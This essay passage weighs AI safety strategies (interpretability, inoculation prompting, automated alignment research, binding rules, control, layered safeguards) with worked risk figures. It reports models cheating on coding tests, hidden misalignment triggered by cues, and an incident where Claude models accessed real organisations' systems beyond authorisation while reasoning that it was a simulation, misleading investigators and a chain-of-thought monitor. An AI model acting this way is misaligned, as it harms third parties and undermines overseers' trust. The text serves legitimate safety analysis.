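Better targets and restraint together reduce risk slightly more than legibility alone, but they are two interventions. Halving only the proxy route leaves a risk of 0.188, and halving only the competition route leaves 0.210. If each intervention takes the same resources, legibility is the best one to start with. All three together leave a risk of 0.102. Legibility also removes slightly more risk once the other routes are smaller (0.065 instead of 0.060), because fewer of the systems it keeps from failing then fail for another reason.

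The ranking changes easily:

| Assumption | Risk with legibility | Risk with the other two routes halved |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.171 | 0.166 |
| Legibility also leads people to fix a fifth of bad proxies | 0.152 | 0.166 |
| Developers correct only half of the hidden goals they find | 0.201 | 0.166 |
| Hidden goals have a probability of 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.259 |
| Hidden goals have a probability of 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.120 |

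With the original numbers otherwise unchanged, legibility ranks first if it removes more than 75% of the risk from the hidden-goal route, if the probability of a hidden goal is above about 0.106, or if it prompts people to fix just one bad proxy in twenty. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the example treats every misaligned system as equally harmful. People who agree about how misalignment arises could therefore still reasonably disagree about what to fund.

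### Amodei's case for interpretability

Amodei argues mainly from timing. In his 2025 essay, he expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that might be too late. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

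He wants developers to alternate such diagnosis with training, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. Interpretability might also help against misuse. Developers now discover jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, only by trying them. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block whole classes at once. That benefit matters when comparing interpretability with other approaches, even though it has nothing to do with misaligned goals.

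Amodei's optimism came partly from research on circuits, groups of concepts that work together inside a network. When a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers can trace how "Dallas" activates "Texas", which helps activate "Austin". But they had found only a few circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

The 2027 goal still looked distant in 2026. In the auditing tests with planted faults, the most helpful tools did not examine the models' internals. Anthropic's investigation of several security incidents showed that the company had done no better with faults that nobody had planted.

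### Changing what training teaches

Developers can sometimes prevent a bad tendency without understanding the network. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. Suppose a developer has a set of programming problems whose solutions cheat by passing the one visible test and failing on most other inputs. Training on them would normally teach a model to cheat. The developer instead adds an instruction to each problem asking for this kind of solution, then trains the model on the same answers. When people later use the model without that instruction, it cheats less than it would have after ordinary training.

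A simplified calculation suggests why. If a model gives the training answer with probability $p$, its error is $-\ln p$, and training pushes up that answer's score in proportion to $1-p$. If the training answer is a cheat, a model that would cheat 5% of the time under the ordinary instruction gets a push of 0.95. If the added line raises that rate to 80%, the push is only 0.20, so training should change the model's general habits less.

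Wichers and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four added instructions they tried, it solved more problems correctly after training than before. The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This fits the calculation, but Qwen is an exception, because some instructions worked even though none made it cheat before training. The method can also be sensitive to wording. It was much less effective against flattery when the instruction told the model to "respond", instead of "behave", as if the user's answer was right.

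Anthropic tried a similar change in its 2025 experiments on models that learned to cheat in coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed reduced the spread of misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has begun to use the technique when training Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that such fixes can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They first tested a simpler remedy, mixing bad training examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With an instruction to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%.

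Adding an instruction to the training examples had a similar weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When later given no instruction, the model behaved much better, but telling it that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought misaligned answers back. The same statement did not produce misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

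These experiments used small sets of examples, mostly written by other models, while Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts. That difference probably favours Anthropic's method. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers lowered misalignment under the original training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped.

Still, legibility becomes more valuable when a fix leaves misalignment that an unknown cue can trigger. Dubiński and colleagues knew to try Python formatting because they had chosen the training data. A developer who did not know that the data contained bad examples would probably not guess the cue, and the standard tests would show no misalignment.

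### Automating the search for fixes

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes a way to automate the search for better training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about half an hour and shared the results. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had also reduced flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help.

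Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A model that rose from 0.40 to 0.70 out of 1 had closed half the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of one gap and none of another scored zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting one flawed benchmark. They also hid one benchmark from the agents, and the leading method for every problem beat the untrained model on that benchmark.

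For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. The models may also have become less useful. Their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the researchers' check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

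In a further test with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

The agents usually worked from the models' behaviour, but some methods against jailbreaks also edited a pattern inside the network that is linked to refusing requests. That idea comes from interpretability research, so the two approaches overlap. More importantly, the agents need a benchmark for the problem they are fixing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may not have one. Someone must first discover those failures, by testing the models' behaviour or examining their internals.

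### Rules that bind every competitor

Better training methods help only if developers use them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call what developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance, the "safety tax". A company that takes on a high safety tax alone may fall behind its rivals, but a rule that imposes it on every company removes that disadvantage. By contrast, knowing the exact odds of disaster did not stop teams in the race models from cutting their precautions.

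Enforcement is easier when regulators can see what companies are doing. In the example of the two video apps, the harmful program earns a firm 3 more whatever its rival does. A fine deters the firm only if

$$\text{chance of getting caught}\times\text{fine}>3.$$

A fine of 4 is enough if regulators catch more than three offenders in four. If they catch half, the fine must exceed 6, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 30. Legible programs could make a rule easier to enforce by helping regulators catch more offenders.

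Amodei's plan for interpretability also depends on incentives. He wants export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that time to get interpretability ready. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he thinks the pressure between them would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He would require companies to disclose their safety practices but not yet to scan their models, because nobody knows what a scanning law should specify. Disclosure lets outsiders compare companies but does not by itself stop a company from neglecting safety.

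The case for binding rules is mostly theoretical. Models of competition show why a company might need a rule, but they don't show whether a government could write a good one, detect violations abroad or keep up with the technology.

Control means limiting what a system can do, whatever its objective. Marklund and colleagues conclude that this is the only way to avoid catastrophe if a sufficiently capable system pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes.

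### Four incidents at Anthropic

A 2026 investigation by Anthropic offers a rare comparison of how different safeguards perform on the same problem. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The models' written reasoning at first misled the investigators. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's first report largely accepted this. The investigators got better evidence by restarting the model partway through the incident and editing what it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing with its task. Interpretability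 tools gave only weak support for this conclusion, and the company's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Training seems to have helped even though nobody found a definitive root cause. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated version of one of the tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

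Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Here, limiting access would have worked better than any attempt to understand the models. Anthropic still wants models to behave well when such limits fail. It also argues for coordinated and verifiable limits on the pace of AI development so that safety work can keep up. These are the company's own findings, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

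### Safeguards that fail together

Using several imperfect safeguards works well only if they fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, which is far better than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. But if all ten fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%, no better than using one of them alone.

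A small overlap in the safeguards' failures is enough to remove most of the benefit. If one case in a hundred defeats all ten safeguards, perhaps because the model can recognise tests, the ten together are no better than the single safeguard, however independent their other failures are.

Anthropic's investigation contains an example of such an overlap. One of the company's new monitors reads a model's chain of thought after the event. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor wrongly concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, as the human investigators had. A second reader of the same text would have added little protection.

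Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of these conditions, including deception that emerges early in training and tasks whose results are hard to judge. Training on another AI's ratings is vulnerable to the same five, and the two AIs might also collude. Representation engineering, which finds and edits patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to only two of the seven. It might fail if deception emerges early, or if the network learns from the editing to deceive more effectively.

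This supports using some interpretability alongside other techniques, even if it is unreliable. If behavioural tests miss 20% of hidden goals, and an internal check independently misses 60%, together they miss only 12%. If the internal check catches only goals that the tests also catch, the two together still miss 20%. Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. They judge what could go wrong but do not estimate how often each condition occurs, so a technique with two weaknesses is not necessarily safer than one with five.

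The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability is best seen as one of many layers of defence. Used this way, it does not have to prove that a model is safe, which would be very hard because a hidden goal might depend on parts of the network that researchers cannot yet explain. On this view, however, an interpretability test that finds no problems cannot replace other precautions.

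### Whether evidence from inside a model would persuade people

Finding a problem helps only if somebody acts on it. Amodei says that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of dangerous AI, and therefore hard to win support for dealing with it. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that evidence from inside a model would solve this. An internal detector might indicate that an action will have terrible consequences when nobody can understand how, even after an explanation. He doesn't expect this to convince enough people to take expensive measures, such as withdrawing the model, even if the detector has strong theoretical and experimental support.

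Some of this reluctance would be reasonable. Suppose that 100 models in 1,000 have hidden goals, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 90 models with hidden goals and 45 without, so a third of its alarms would be false. A company that had spent heavily on a model would want further evidence before abandoning it.

Greenblatt still sees several uses for such tools. They could lead researchers to a situation where the model does something plainly bad that anyone can observe. They could help show whether an ambiguous act was deliberate sabotage or an accident. Staff who trust the evidence could handle the model more carefully, and a company could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act when a detector raises an alarm. Such a contract would combine legibility with incentives, because it settles the response before anyone knows how burdensome it will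 be.

He may be too pessimistic about detectors that build up a good track record. People who can't interpret medical scans still trust them because doctors have compared many scans with what surgeons later found. Greenblatt allows that internal evidence could suffice if it also predicts behaviour well. It is therefore important to test interpretability tools on problems whose answers people can check, even though the tools would matter most where people can't check the answers.

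### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

The harshest criticism concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its individual units and circuits. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that this approach rests on a misunderstanding of complex systems. They note that meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fit in a paragraph. They suggest that if such a short explanation were accurate, the model could probably have been much smaller.

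They also point to the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drive a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of units involved in one task in a large language model, and their explanation of what the units did worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders after these did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should get fewer resources.

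The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because a useful explanation doesn't have to cover the whole model. An auditor might find out whether a model is lying without explaining how it writes poetry. Opacity of goal can be reduced while most of the mechanism remains opaque. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument when they point out that short explanations tend to leave out unusual cases. Auditors care most about those cases, since a hidden goal may appear only after a rare trigger.

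Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which still involves looking inside networks. Dung and Mai use the same technique to represent interpretability in their comparison. Dung and Mai's finding that interpretability fails in different ways therefore supports looking inside networks, but not the unit-by-unit approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott attack. Working with larger patterns, as representation engineering does, is also unproven. In the auditing tests, adjusting a model's internal numbers to make it more honest left auditors less successful than just chatting with it did.

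### Which intervention addresses which route

| Route | Legibility | Better objectives and training | Incentives | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden learned goal | Could reveal the goal before release | Can make the goal less likely, but may leave it behind a trigger | Can make developers look for it and act on what they find | Limits the damage while the goal is undetected |
| Known proxy | Helps outsiders more than the developer, who already knows the target | Addresses the cause directly | Needed if the owner profits from the bad proxy | Can stop optimisation before it does the most harm |
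| Competition | Helps rivals and regulators check who is complying | Helps if the better system costs little to use | Addresses the cause directly | Works only if competitors do not abandon the limits |

How best to spend additional money depends partly on who is spending it. A developer can study its own models, improve their training and restrict what those models can access. It cannot make its rivals do the same, so a government that funds only interpretability would neglect the work that companies are least able to do themselves.
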